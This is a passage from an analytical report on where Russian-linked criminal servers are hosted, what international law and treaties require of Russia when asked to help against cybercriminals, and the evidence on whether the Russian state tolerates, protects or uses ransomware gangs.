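Seizures are a misleading guide to where criminal servers are. The Gootloader and Zservers seizures, for example, both took place in the Netherlands, but Dutch police can only seize servers there, so their record would look the same if Russia held ten times as many. The seizures prove that hosters with Russian ties put large numbers of machines in Western Europe, but they don't show what share stayed in Russia.

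A count by the security firm Hunt.io avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on police access. From 12 March to 12 June 2026, Hunt.io looked for malicious infrastructure in Belarus, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Moldova, Poland, Romania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. It found 3,923 active command-and-control servers at 302 providers across the ten countries (Antipov, 2026, *Cobalt Strike, Mirai, инфостилеры под одной крышей*).

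One Bulgarian company, Friendhosting, accounted for 2,100 of them, or about 53.5%. Antipov gives no separate figure for Russia, but Russian providers must have had less than the remaining 46.5%, because that also covers eight other countries and the rest of Bulgaria. These percentages come from a sample that leaves out the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and every other country outside the region. If the count is roughly right, an ordinary commercial host in an EU state had more of these servers than all Russian providers combined.

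Some of the "command-and-control" servers in this count may be harmless, because the largest category, with 1,277 addresses, was Keitaro, a commercial program for directing web traffic that advertisers use as well as criminals. Sorting servers by provider also doesn't show where the machines are, since a Bulgarian firm can rent out servers in other countries. And the count covers all kinds of malicious control servers, only some of which ransomware gangs use.

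Within the Stark network, most of the attacks that ELLIO recorded in the 90 days before late May 2026 came from WorkTitans, the part registered in the Netherlands. Attacks came from about 107 different addresses in the main WorkTitans network. The Russian branch, UFO Hosting in Moscow, was persistent, but its activity was low.

### Why criminals rent in Western Europe

Speed and reliability partly explain the use of servers in the Netherlands. The country has some of Europe's largest internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, and MIRhosting offered high-capacity links to exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. A server there can quickly move stolen files or flood a European website with traffic.

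Traffic from a Dutch address also looks ordinary. A company in Denmark or Germany can block connections from Russia and lose little, but it can't easily block the Netherlands, where many of its own suppliers keep their servers. ELLIO points out that flooding attacks are harder to filter when they come from inside Europe. The same should apply to phishing pages and the servers that receive stolen data.

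The evidence on price is less direct. MaxiDed resold legitimate companies' servers at low prices, which suggests that ordinary commercial hosting is cheap enough for criminals to treat as disposable, but doesn't show that hosting in Russia costs more.

For criminals, the main drawback of hosting in Western Europe is the police, who act slowly. Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber told Bloomberg that Russian hackers depend on Western hardware more than they like to admit, and get away with it because closing a rogue host takes so long, The Next Web reports. In the Stark case it took a year, during which WorkTitans' activity grew to more than two million scanning sessions a month on ELLIO's decoys.

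Criminals would have more reason to keep machines in Russia if servers elsewhere were seized faster or if suppliers were prosecuted, since a data-centre owner who fears a sanctions case may cut the power without waiting for a court. But victims could block machines in Russia more easily, and being hard to block is part of what criminals now pay for. The machines would also be within reach of the Russian police, who had Volosovik under house arrest in April 2026.

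Operators would most likely split their infrastructure between Russia and other countries. Leak sites, backups and stolen data could move to Russia with little disruption, because Tor hides a site's location anyway and stored files don't need an IP address with a good reputation. Phishing pages and relays work better near their victims. Volosovik's fast-flux service already put relays in front of the main servers, and an operator could keep those servers in Russia while replacing the relays abroad as needed.

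### What a foreign court can reach

Operators are hardest to reach if they stay in Russia, as Media Land's have. But the people who run a network sheltered in Russia may live elsewhere, within reach of police. Reportedly, none of the four men whom European authorities sanctioned or arrested over Stark was living in Russia, and Dutch police were able to arrest two of them at home.

A foreign court can freeze a company's assets or cut it off from its suppliers wherever it has dealings abroad. But companies are also the easiest part of the infrastructure to replace. A new Moldovan firm appeared in the registry five days after the leak and took over Stark's main network number within another three days.

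Seizing machines does the most damage, but a court can order it only within its own jurisdiction. The Dutch seizure destroyed customers' data and took WorkTitans' servers in two data centres, yet the company stayed online, probably with equipment in other countries. Seizing all of its machines would have required several courts to act on the same day, and the Russian branch would still have been out of reach.

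At a site like Kirishi, the upstream connection is the main remaining target for foreign authorities. If the site's immediate provider is Russian, a foreign court can act only against carriers further upstream, which would be reluctant to cut off all the traffic because much of it is ordinary traffic from other Russian customers. Media Land's machines outside Russia are more exposed. The EU sanctioned Media Land, ML Cloud and Volosovik on 13 July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, so a Dutch or Finnish company that keeps supplying them now risks the kind of case that Zinad and Nesterenko face.

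## What does the law require of Russia when another state asks for help?

A government that traces an attack to Russia can ask Russia to hand over the suspect, prosecute him in Russia, supply evidence, or stop the attack. Russian law forbids handing over Russian citizens but allows the other kinds of help. Some treaties oblige Russia to consider requests for that help but leave it a lot of room to refuse.

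### Citizens and foreigners

Article 61 of the constitution and Article 13 of the Criminal Code bar the extradition of Russian citizens. The ban covers Volosovik and his two co-defendants in the Media Land case, whom American prosecutors describe as Russian nationals.

Foreigners living in Russia have no such protection. Article 462 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, in the English text published by the University of Nottingham, allows extradition under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that Russia expects the other state to do the same in return. The Prosecutor General or a deputy decides, and the suspect can appeal to a court. Russia therefore could not cite the constitution as a reason for refusing to extradite a Moldovan hoster living in Moscow.

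Many countries ban the extradition of their own citizens. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords that Article 61 was "not an unusual position" and that many EU partners had similar provisions (Hansard, 1995). France and Germany, for example, do not extradite their nationals to the United States. States with such a ban usually accept a duty to consider prosecuting those citizens at home, which lawyers call "extradite or prosecute". It is therefore fairer to judge Russia by whether it prosecutes the people it won't extradite.

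Russian prosecutors have the powers they need. Article 12 of the Criminal Code extends Russian law to crimes that citizens commit abroad (UNODC's *The Criminal Code of Russian Federation* gives an older English translation). The current version applies unless a foreign court has already ruled on the same crime. Prosecutors may not need Article 12 for a hacker who never leaves St Petersburg, since he has arguably committed the crime in Russia.

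The main hacking offences in Russia's criminal code are unauthorised access to computer data (Article 272), making, using or spreading malicious programs (Article 273), and breaking the rules for operating computer systems and networks (Article 274). None of them requires the victim to be Russian. Parliament has kept adding to this chapter of the code. According to a Russian prosecutor's notice, new offences took effect in September 2025 that cover the illegal use of equipment for routing phone calls and the illegal transfer of phone numbers. Phone fraud is a common complaint among Russians, which may explain these additions.

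A hoster is harder to charge than a hacker because none of the three main articles was written for someone who rents a server to a criminal. Prosecutors would probably have to show that the hoster knowingly helped with the crime, much as American prosecutors must in the Media Land case. A foreign request could at least give Russian police a victim's complaint, which Gostev says they lacked in 2007.

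### The older treaties

The United States and Russia have no extradition treaty, but they have a mutual legal assistance treaty, signed in June 1999 and in force from January 2002. It lets each country ask the other to take testimony, hand over records, search premises and seize evidence. Either country may refuse a request that would harm its security or "other essential interests", and the treaty sets no fixed deadline for a reply.

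European countries have a stronger legal claim to Russia's help. Russia ratified the 1957 European Convention on Extradition in 1999 and remained a party after it left the Council of Europe in 2022. Under the convention, a country that refuses to extradite its own citizen must pass the case to its prosecutors if asked, although they need not bring charges.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the most important treaty on cybercrime. Its parties agree to make hacking a crime, preserve electronic evidence quickly and staff a 24-hour contact point. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped to prepare the convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

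Russia's stated objection is to Article 32, which lets investigators in one country open data stored in another without asking the second country's government. They may do so only if the data is public or someone with the legal authority to disclose it agrees. OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* cites a 2014 article in which the Russian official Andrey Krutskikh and the academic Anatoly Streltsov argued that such cross-border investigations violate state sovereignty.

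Alexander Seger, who was executive secretary of the convention's committee, rejects this explanation. Writing in Just Security, he points out that G8 ministers had agreed to the same provision in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia stayed out because it had little interest in effective cooperation and because most members did not share its wish for state control over information. Seger is defending a treaty he spent years administering, and his account of Russia's motives is an inference. The sovereignty objection has some substance, since Article 32 does bypass the local government, but it can't explain why Russia refused help in cases where investigators asked the government first.

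### The UN convention signed in Hanoi

Russia proposed a global treaty of its own instead, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea signed it the day it opened for signature in Hanoi, 25 October 2025, as did Britain, Australia and the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Germany and Canada followed in the summer of 2026, and the Netherlands, India and Norway signed in September. By the end of that month the convention had 95 signatories, but the United States and Ukraine had not signed.

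The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications. By mid-November 2026 it had three, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. Russia had not ratified it. Meduza reported in August that the government would send it to parliament by the end of the year with reservations, whose content was still unknown.

If the convention takes effect, a member will be able to make the following requests, according to the text the Council of the European Union has published.

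| Request | What the other state must do | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extradite a suspect | Treat the convention's offences as extraditable | Rely on its own law, including a ban on extraditing citizens |
| Arrest a suspect urgently before extradition | Nothing; it "may" take him into custody | No reason needed |
| Prosecute a citizen it won't extradite | Submit the case to its prosecutors "without undue delay" | Its prosecutors can decide against charges, as they could in a similar domestic case |
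| Preserve data | Keep the data for at least 60 days | Cite its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, among other grounds |
| Search for, seize or disclose data | Respond, and do so faster if the data may disappear | Cite the same interests, or the fact that the conduct is not a crime under its own law |

The duty to submit a case for prosecution is the most useful to a state whose suspect is in Russia, but it applies only when the suspect's nationality is the sole reason for refusing extradition. A government that also claimed the charges were political could argue that the duty does not apply. A state that denies legal assistance must first consult the requesting state and give its reasons. Ignoring a request would therefore be a breach, but a state that met these requirements could still refuse.

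The convention defines an emergency as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". A ransomware attack would probably qualify if it hit a hospital but not if it hit a bank. Each member must keep a contact point open day and night for requests for help, which can include providing electronic data to avert an emergency. The contact point only has to facilitate this help, unless domestic law lets it act directly.

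This emergency provision covers data and does not mention disconnecting a machine. A state could ask Russia to seize a server through ordinary legal assistance, either in writing or, if the request is urgent and both states agree, orally. If an AI system acted without an operator and no person intended the attack, it might be unclear whether there was a crime to investigate, because the convention's hacking offences require someone to have acted intentionally.

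Even if the United States joined, its dealings with Russia might change little, because when two members already have a legal assistance treaty, that treaty's procedures continue to apply unless both agree to use the new ones.

Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* identifies one way to put pressure on Russia. A member that thinks Russia has broken its duty to cooperate or prosecute could seek negotiations, then arbitration, and could go to the International Court of Justice if the two sides were unable to organise the arbitration within six months. Members may opt out of this procedure, and all three states that have ratified the convention so far have done so. Russia did not opt out of similar clauses in the UN conventions on corruption and organised crime, and if it opted out here it would lose the right to sue others. A court case would still take years, so although it could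 punish Russia for refusing to help, it would come too late to stop an attack.

Russian officials present the convention as a tool against havens. Grigory Lukyantsev of the foreign ministry said in November that it would remove the "grey zones" where international criminal groups hide, RAPSI reported. Seger thinks Russia is unlikely to cooperate in good faith. Russia had the legal power to prosecute its hackers before the convention, so a new treaty duty is unlikely to change much unless the government wants to prosecute them.

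Talks on an additional protocol are due to start in Vienna in January 2027. Russia wants it to cover extremism, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and the use of AI for unlawful purposes, among other offences. If states agreed on an offence of AI misuse, it could be easier to request help against a person using a dangerous system. But Seger warns that Russia may use the convention to pursue dissidents abroad, and broader offences would add to that risk.

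### Must a state stop attacks from its territory?

Extradition and evidence mostly matter after a crime, but other rules concern what a state should do during an attack. In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report, though the experts described its norms as voluntary.

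The norm fits ransomware poorly because an internationally wrongful act is, in law, a state's breach of its own obligations, and a ransomware gang is not a state. Another norm in the same report fits criminal activity better. Under it, states should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity coming from their territory when it targets another country's critical infrastructure. This comes close to a duty to switch off a server on request, but it too is voluntary.

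Older law might impose a binding duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships, because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. This duty, which lawyers call "due diligence", requires a government to take the reasonable steps open to it once it knows of an attack, but not to prevent every attack.

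France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that due diligence already binds states in cyberspace, because they see no reason to exempt computers from a general rule about territory. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of state practice to support such an obligation, and Britain has also said that state practice does not yet establish a specific rule for cyberspace. Sceptics note that states called the UN norm voluntary, which would be odd if they thought the law already required the same conduct. Some also worry that they would have to police everything that passes through their networks.

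The United States and Britain weaken their case against Russia by holding that states have no binding duty to stop private criminals. They can accuse Russia of ignoring a norm it accepted, but on their view, merely failing to stop the criminals breaks no general rule of law. The Netherlands is more consistent because it accepts a binding duty that other states could invoke against it, since Dutch data centres held many of Stark's servers. Even under the Dutch view, an accuser would have to show that Russia knew about a particular server. A detailed notice with the server's address would help show this, though Russia could still dispute the evidence.

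### Acting without consent

Some governments argue that they may use force against an armed group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. The United States made this argument in 2014 to justify striking Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Supporters of the doctrine say the right of self-defence would mean little if attackers could escape it by operating from a country that leaves them alone. Russia objected to the strikes. Critics of the doctrine say it exposes countries to attack even if they have attacked nobody, and lets the state using force judge for itself whether the other country was unwilling.

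The argument would rarely apply to ransomware, because self-defence requires an armed attack, which most governments take to mean harm on the scale of a military strike. Stolen data and lost money fall well short of that, but a cyberattack that killed many people might qualify.

International law offers two narrower justifications for acting without consent, neither of which allows the use of force. One, countermeasures, lets a state break an obligation it owes another state to make that state stop its unlawful conduct. To use countermeasures against Russia for sheltering criminals, a government must first show that Russia has broken a binding rule, so it would need to win the argument over due diligence.

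The other is a plea of necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage another state's essential interests. The plea could cover action against a dangerous AI system even if the host country had done nothing unlawful. But a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, which could be a problem for a government whose companies built the system, particularly if it had failed to regulate them.

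The Hanoi convention would not help here, because it gives members no right to carry out another state's official functions on that state's territory. But a government needs none of these arguments to act against machines, companies or network connections within its own borders, as the Dutch did against WorkTitans.

### Arrests abroad and competing requests

Since Russia won't hand over its citizens, American prosecutors often wait for them to travel. US agents took custody of Roman Seleznev in the Maldives in 2014, which the Russian foreign ministry called a kidnapping. An American court later sentenced him to 27 years for stealing and selling payment-card data. In 2021 Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a Moscow technology company, and Switzerland extradited him to the United States. A jury convicted him of trading shares using information from stolen earnings reports.

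Russia has sometimes responded to such arrests by seeking the suspect's extradition itself. Czech police arrested Yevgeniy Nikulin in Prague in 2016 on American charges of hacking LinkedIn and other companies. Russia then requested his extradition over a small online theft from 2009. The Czech justice minister sent him to the United States in 2018.

Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik in 2017 at the request of the United States, which accused him of laundering billions of dollars through the cryptocurrency exchange BTC-e. France also wanted him, and Russia sought him on lesser fraud charges. Greece sent him to France, where a court convicted him of money laundering, and in 2022 he was flown via Greece to the United States.

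Under the European Convention on Extradition, a country that receives several requests for the same person must consider how serious the offences are, where they took place, when each request arrived, the suspect's nationality and whether he could later be extradited to another state. A Russian suspect's nationality favours Russia's request, but the possibility of later extradition counts against it, because Russia's constitution bars extraditing a citizen to any other country once he is back.

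Some of Russia's requests may be genuine, since a suspect can commit crimes in several countries. But in Nikulin's case Russia showed no public interest in a seven-year-old theft until another country had arrested him on much more serious charges. That suggests the request was at least partly a way to bring him home.

### The prisoner exchanges

Russia has also recovered suspects and convicts by trading prisoners. At least four men accused or convicted of cybercrime returned this way between August 2024 and January 2026:

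| Returned to Russia | Legal position when released | The exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Seleznev, August 2024 | Serving 27 years in the United States | A deal among several countries that freed the journalist Evan Gershkovich and 15 others |
| Vladislav Klyushin, August 2024 | Serving nine years in the United States | The same deal |
| Alexander Vinnik, February 2025 | Had pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money, but had not been sentenced | Marc Fogel, an American teacher |
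| Daniil Kasatkin, January 2026 | In France, facing extradition to the United States | Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher |

Kasatkin, a professional basketball player, is the only one of the four whom prosecutors accused of working for a ransomware gang, allegedly as a ransom negotiator. He denied it, and his lawyer said he had bought a second-hand computer and knew little about the technology. The United States had identified him as a suspect and persuaded France to arrest him, but France then exchanged him for Vinatier, a French citizen imprisoned in Russia, so no American court would hear the case. Le Petit Journal's *Vinatier libéré, qui sont les otages français encore détenus à l'étranger* (2026) dates Vinatier's release to 8 January 2026.

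Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that such exchanges indicate, but do not prove, that valuable cybercriminals can serve as political assets for Russia. The August 2024 deal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia's main aim was to recover Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for murder, and several of the others who went home were spies. Seleznev and Klyushin may have been minor additions. The exchanges for Vinnik and Kasatkin are stronger evidence, since each man was the only prisoner publicly named on the Russian side when his deal was announced.

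Prisoner exchanges give Russian hackers arrested abroad some chance of early release, though Seleznev spent ten years in custody before his, and few suspects could count on being chosen. The exchanges also give Russia a reason to hold foreigners it can trade. Euronews' *Russia detains Swedish citizen as Moscow eyes future prisoner swaps* (2026) linked an arrest in October to that aim. A country that detains a Russian suspect for the United States therefore has to consider the risk to its own citizens in Russia.

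## Does the Russian state tolerate, protect or use these groups?

Russian prosecutors could charge hackers who attack foreigners, but they seldom do. The U.S. Treasury says Russia offers cybercriminals "safe harbor", a term that describes the result but not the cause. There are four common explanations. Russian police may lack the skills or staff to catch the hackers. Officials may take bribes to leave them alone. The government may not mind crimes whose victims are abroad. Or the security services may manage the gangs as an asset, protecting them in return for stolen information and other favours.

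More than one of these can be true of the same gang, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state lacks capacity | Hackers get away with robbing Russians too | Quick, well-informed arrests whenever the government wants them |
| Officials take bribes | Safety depends on who pays whom, and ends if the money stops or a rival agency steps in | Lasting protection for people who pay nothing |
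| The state does not mind harm abroad | Hackers are safe if they leave Russians alone, and nobody asks them for favours | Requests from the security services |
| The state manages the gangs as an asset | The services give gangs tasks and shield the useful ones even at a diplomatic cost | Arrests that bear no relation to a gang's usefulness |

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Western indictments and sanctions notices, leaked messages between gang members, and companies that sell threat intelligence. Courts have tested little of it because most of the suspects stay in Russia. Criminals also have reasons to exaggerate their connections to the state.

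### The rule against attacking Russia

Most Russian-language ransomware groups avoid victims in Russia and nearby countries, and some program their malware to do so. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) reproduces a list of 17 keyboard settings that one strain of malware looked for on each computer it reached. The malware quit if any of them was installed. The list included Russian, Ukrainian, Belarusian, Georgian, Armenian, several Central Asian languages and Syrian Arabic.

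The check is crude because it would spare a Russian speaker's laptop in Berlin but could fail to recognize a Russian company's computer that had only an English keyboard. Ransomware-as-a-service groups also forbid their affiliates from attacking these countries.

The rule is good evidence against the idea that Russia lacks capacity, because gangs would have little reason to give up so many victims if they thought the Russian police couldn't catch them. The idea once had some truth in it. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) reports that in the early 2010s Sergei Mikhailov, deputy head of the FSB's cybercrime centre, said the service had too few technical experts and relied on informants to watch criminal forums. A shortage of experts might explain why the police don't look for people who rob foreigners, but not why they leave alone suspects whom foreign police have already identified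 by name and photograph.

The Lurk gang, which stole mainly from Russians, fared worse. Russia arrested its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, in 2016. He has since claimed from jail that an FSB officer told him to attack Russian companies, but he has an obvious motive to blame someone else, and Recorded Future found no confirmation of his claim.

The rule is less useful for choosing among the other explanations, because a gang would avoid Russian victims whether it bribed the police, was ignored by the state or worked for the FSB. The Kremlin probably didn't write the list of protected countries, since the list includes Ukraine and Georgia, whose governments were at odds with Moscow long before 2022. Many of the criminals lived in former Soviet countries and may just have wanted to avoid trouble with their local police.

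In its 2025 report, Recorded Future found that ransomware operators had also begun to forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil. It interprets this as an attempt to avoid embarrassing Moscow in front of friendly governments. But it also counted 100 Indian victims on extortion sites in 2024, more than in any other Asian country. Although some of the gangs responsible may have had no connection with Russia, the newer rule seems far from universal.

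### Evgeniy Bogachev and GameOver Zeus

According to a 2014 US indictment, Evgeniy Bogachev ran GameOver Zeus, a botnet of 500,000 to 1 million computers that stole banking passwords. Kharon's *Russian ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Two Members Charged* reports that the US Treasury also holds him responsible for Cryptolocker, an early ransomware program with more than 120,000 American victims.

Recorded Future cites press reports that somebody also searched infected American computers in the botnet for documents containing the words "top secret" or "Department of Defense". A bank thief has little use for such documents, so an intelligence service was probably behind the searches. Ukraine's interior ministry said that Bogachev worked under the supervision of a special FSB unit, and Austin Berglas, a former FBI official, also believed that he was working for Russian intelligence. However,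 Recorded Future gives no further evidence for either statement, and Ukraine had its own reasons to accuse Russia. The state's use of the botnet is therefore an inference, and it is unclear whether Bogachev took orders, sold access or had no choice.

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation in Bogachev's case. While the United States and Russia still worked together on cybercrime, American investigators told the FSB about Zeus and Bogachev's nickname, "slavik".

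US officials came to suspect that giving Russia tips about hackers did more harm than good. Milan Patel, once a senior technology official in the FBI's cyber division, said that suspects the bureau named to the FSB would disappear and later turn up working for the Russian government. In 2009 US agents went to Moscow and shared what they knew about Roman Seleznev, the card thief whom Russia recovered in the 2024 prisoner exchange. A month later Seleznev announced his retirement and deleted his forum profiles. American prosecutors concluded that the FSB had probably warned him, and he had told an associate that the FSB protected him. If so, it may have warned him as a favour to his father, a member of Russia's lower house of parliament, because he paid for protection, or because it wanted to make use of his hacking skills.

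### Evil Corp and the father-in-law

The most detailed official allegations concern Evil Corp, a Moscow gang led by Maksim Yakubets that extorted at least $300 million. In 2019 the US government accused him of working for the FSB. RFE/RL reported that he had allegedly received orders to obtain confidential documents by hacking. The Treasury also said that by April 2018 he was applying for a licence to handle classified information.

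*Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024), from Britain's National Crime Agency, extended these claims to the whole gang, saying that the Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. It also identified Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, as a former high-ranking FSB official who had helped the gang deal with the services. After the American sanctions and indictments of December 2019, Benderskiy allegedly arranged security for senior members and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

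The family tie and Benderskiy's career in the special forces are well established. Outsiders can't check the alleged tasking because, as teiss noted, the agency gave no further details of the operations. Some news reports also stated the claims more firmly than the agency did. According to the agency's paper, as quoted by The Insider, Yakubets was "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with officials of the FSB, the SVR (Russia's foreign intelligence service) and the GRU (its military intelligence service), but teiss reported that he had worked with all three.

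If the British account is right, indifference to foreign victims can't fully explain why Evil Corp was safe in Russia, because the intelligence services were asking the gang to work for them. But Benderskiy's help may not have been state policy. He was Yakubets's father-in-law and might have used his influence to protect him even if the gang had been useless to Russia.

Benderskiy seems to have kept his influence after leaving office. The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy* cites a report by the investigative news outlet Bellingcat that he helped the FSB with the 2019 murder of a Chechen exile in Berlin, for which Germany imprisoned Vadim Krasikov. Few gang leaders are likely to have had such a relative, and Western officials told The Record that the case was exceptional. The National Crime Agency wrote that Evil Corp's relationship with the state went far beyond the "typical" one of "protection,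 payoffs and racketeering". On that view, an ordinary gang's arrangement with officials is closer to bribery.

### The Conti and Trickbot leaks

The gangs' own messages are better evidence of how they deal with the services. In 2022, soon after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked two years of its internal chats. Conti had grown out of Trickbot, a gang that spread malware of the same name. Nershi and Grossman found that Conti ran much like a technology start-up, with recruiters, trainers and project managers, and that most of its work was mundane.

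A few messages concerned the state. According to Nershi and Grossman, the FSB asked Conti to hack a journalistic organisation, and Conti's leaders did so out of patriotism and passed on what they found. Recorded Future identifies the target as Bellingcat but writes only that Conti "supposedly" did this for the FSB. That caution is sensible, because the logs record what gang members told one another about the FSB, and a manager might have invoked the FSB to get a job done.

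In another, more ambiguous exchange, a senior member called "Professor" mentioned his "paying" contacts in the SVR, who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future concludes that he was either informing for the SVR, which would mean the state was using the gang, or bribing the agency to avoid arrest. Conti also broke into Academi, an American private military contractor, in July 2020. The Russian government seems to have received some of the stolen files, but it is unclear whether anyone had asked for them.

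The messages also suggest that state agencies differed in their attitudes to ransomware. Some members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards it, and that the ordinary police and the Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, were on the Americans' side. A gang could therefore have protectors in one agency and still fear a raid by another.

In 2025 German police named Vitaly Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, as "Stern", the founder and leader of Trickbot. BleepingComputer reported that an Interpol notice listed him as wanted in Germany on a charge of being the ringleader. Police said the gang had more than 100 members at times, according to SecurityWeek. Britain and the United States had already sanctioned Kovalev in 2023, saying he had a relationship with Russian intelligence.

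The leaked evidence for that relationship is weaker than it first appears. In chats from another gang, Black Basta, a malware developer called "Chuck" linked a man nicknamed "Bentley" to the FSB. Recorded Future takes Bentley to be Kovalev, but it also lists the nickname for another Trickbot member, Maksim Galochkin. Even if Chuck meant Kovalev, he was passing on what he had heard or believed.

Recorded Future also says Vladimir Plotnikov, a member of the Duma, is probably protecting some Conti members. Its source is a single researcher who said Plotnikov had shared private flights to Dubai with them. Shared flights would show that he knew them, but not that he kept them out of prison.

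By October 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian police action against Kovalev. The German announcement had made it hard for Russia to claim ignorance, but bribery, indifference or a working relationship with the FSB would explain its inaction equally well.

### Black Basta's leader in Armenia

Chuck's remark comes from Black Basta chats leaked in February 2025. German and Ukrainian police have since named a Russian, Oleg Nefedov, as the gang's leader. Armenia detained him in June 2024, and he was free again within days. In the chats, the leader reportedly told an associate that he had asked high-ranking officials to get him out.

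If that is true, it would be a striking case of the state protecting a ransomware boss abroad. His release is a fact, but the claim that Russian officials helped rests on his own account, and he had an interest in looking powerful to people who worked for him. A procedural mistake by the Armenian authorities could also have freed him, as could a bribe paid in Armenia without Moscow's help.

Other messages suggest that the gang's members did not feel safe at home, and did not expect whatever protection their leader had to cover everyone. Recorded Future reports that when one member learned of an arrest linked to another gang, REvil, in November 2023, the group wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data it had shared with the arrested man.

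### Ransomware before elections

Individual cases can't show whether the state influences the gangs' ordinary work, so Nershi and Grossman looked for a political pattern in whom the gangs attack. They collected data from gangs' leak sites between October 2021 and May 2022 and added a security company's data. The combined data covered more than 4,000 victims in 102 countries from May 2019 to May 2022. They then compared attacks by groups based in Russia with attacks by groups based elsewhere.

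The main test concerned national elections in the six democracies with the most victims, which SC Media lists as the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Britain. The researchers found that attacks rose before elections among Russian groups alone, which is hard to explain as an ordinary business cycle because gangs don't choose election dates. Nershi told SC Media that Russian and non-Russian groups behaved much alike five or six months before an election, but that Russian attacks began to increase about four months before.

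Nershi and Grossman suggest two reasons. The gangs may have been targeting election infrastructure, or hackers the state had hired for other operations may have used the same break-ins to make money on the side. The second explanation would not require anyone in the government to order a ransomware attack. They also tested whether Russian groups attacked richer companies, which might have suggested that the groups had state resources, and found no evidence of this.

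The election result is fragile because six countries hold only a handful of national elections in three years, so one or two busy gangs could account for much of the increase. Leak sites also leave out many victims who paid promptly. If Russian gangs published more victims' names before elections, or if fewer victims paid, the data would show a rise even if the number of attacks had stayed the same. The study makes political influence more plausible, but it can't show whether the gangs were following orders or acting opportunistically.

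### The World Cybercrime Index

The other large study, *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024), examines where cybercriminals live. It surveyed 92 investigators and intelligence specialists between March and October 2021. For each of five types of crime, the experts named up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated the offenders in each country from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill.

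A country's score for one type of crime is its average rating multiplied by the share of experts who named it, then by ten. If half the experts named a country and gave it an average of 8, it would score 40 out of 100. The overall index combines all five types in a similar way. Russia came first "by a considerable margin", followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania, according to the University of Oxford's *Mapping Global Cybercriminals* (2024).

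The index measures expert opinion, not the number of crimes, so *Most cybercriminal threats are concentrated in just a few countries* (2024) goes further than its method allows when it claims that six countries produce most cybercrime. The researchers recruited many of the experts through personal contacts and surveyed them only in English. They acknowledge that geopolitical bias may have affected the scores.

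The survey excluded state hackers, so Russia's first place does not directly measure state support. The experts ranked Ukraine second, even though its police had joined international investigations and arrested prominent ransomware suspects. Nershi and Grossman point out that both countries have good technical universities and few well-paid technology jobs. Those conditions can produce many cybercriminals without state help. Russia differs from Ukraine in how seldom it arrests them.

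### Recorded Future's "managed market"

Recorded Future has made the most sustained attempt to fit the cases into one account. Its 2021 report sorts ties between criminals and the state into three kinds:

- **Direct associations** connect a particular official or agency to a criminal. The main example is Dmitry Dokuchaev, a hacker whom the FSB reportedly recruited by threatening to prosecute him. He became an FSB major, and in 2017 the United States charged him with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo.
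- **Indirect affiliations** are cases where nobody has established such a connection but the state appears to be using criminals' tools or people. GameOver Zeus is the main example.
- **Tacit agreement** covers crimes that happen to serve Russian interests and that the government ignores.

The last category is too broad to test. Much crime against Western companies arguably serves Russian interests, so almost any unpunished gang would qualify. Recorded Future argues that the state's surveillance powers let it see much of what criminals do and stop them if it wishes. But the same report includes Mikhailov's admission that the FSB was short of experts, at least in the early 2010s.

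Recorded Future's 2025 report argues that since 2023 Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them through "selective enforcement". It says Russia acts against people of little use to it, such as money launderers, when foreign pressure makes them hard to ignore, but protects senior ransomware operators who supply intelligence. The report contrasts the roughly 100 people Russia said it had detained over the Cryptex exchange and a related payment service with the lack of action against Kovalev.

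That contrast has other possible explanations. Launderers hold cash, cars and property that investigators can seize and display, and the case may have been easier to prove. Different agencies may also have been involved, since the Investigative Committee handled Cryptex, while the gangs' alleged friends are in the intelligence services. The report's timeline of Russian enforcement lists only eight events between July 2024 and June 2025, and it ties only two of them directly to Operation Endgame, the Western campaign that supposedly prompted the change. Recorded Future treats these events, like the prisoner exchanges, as indications, not proof.

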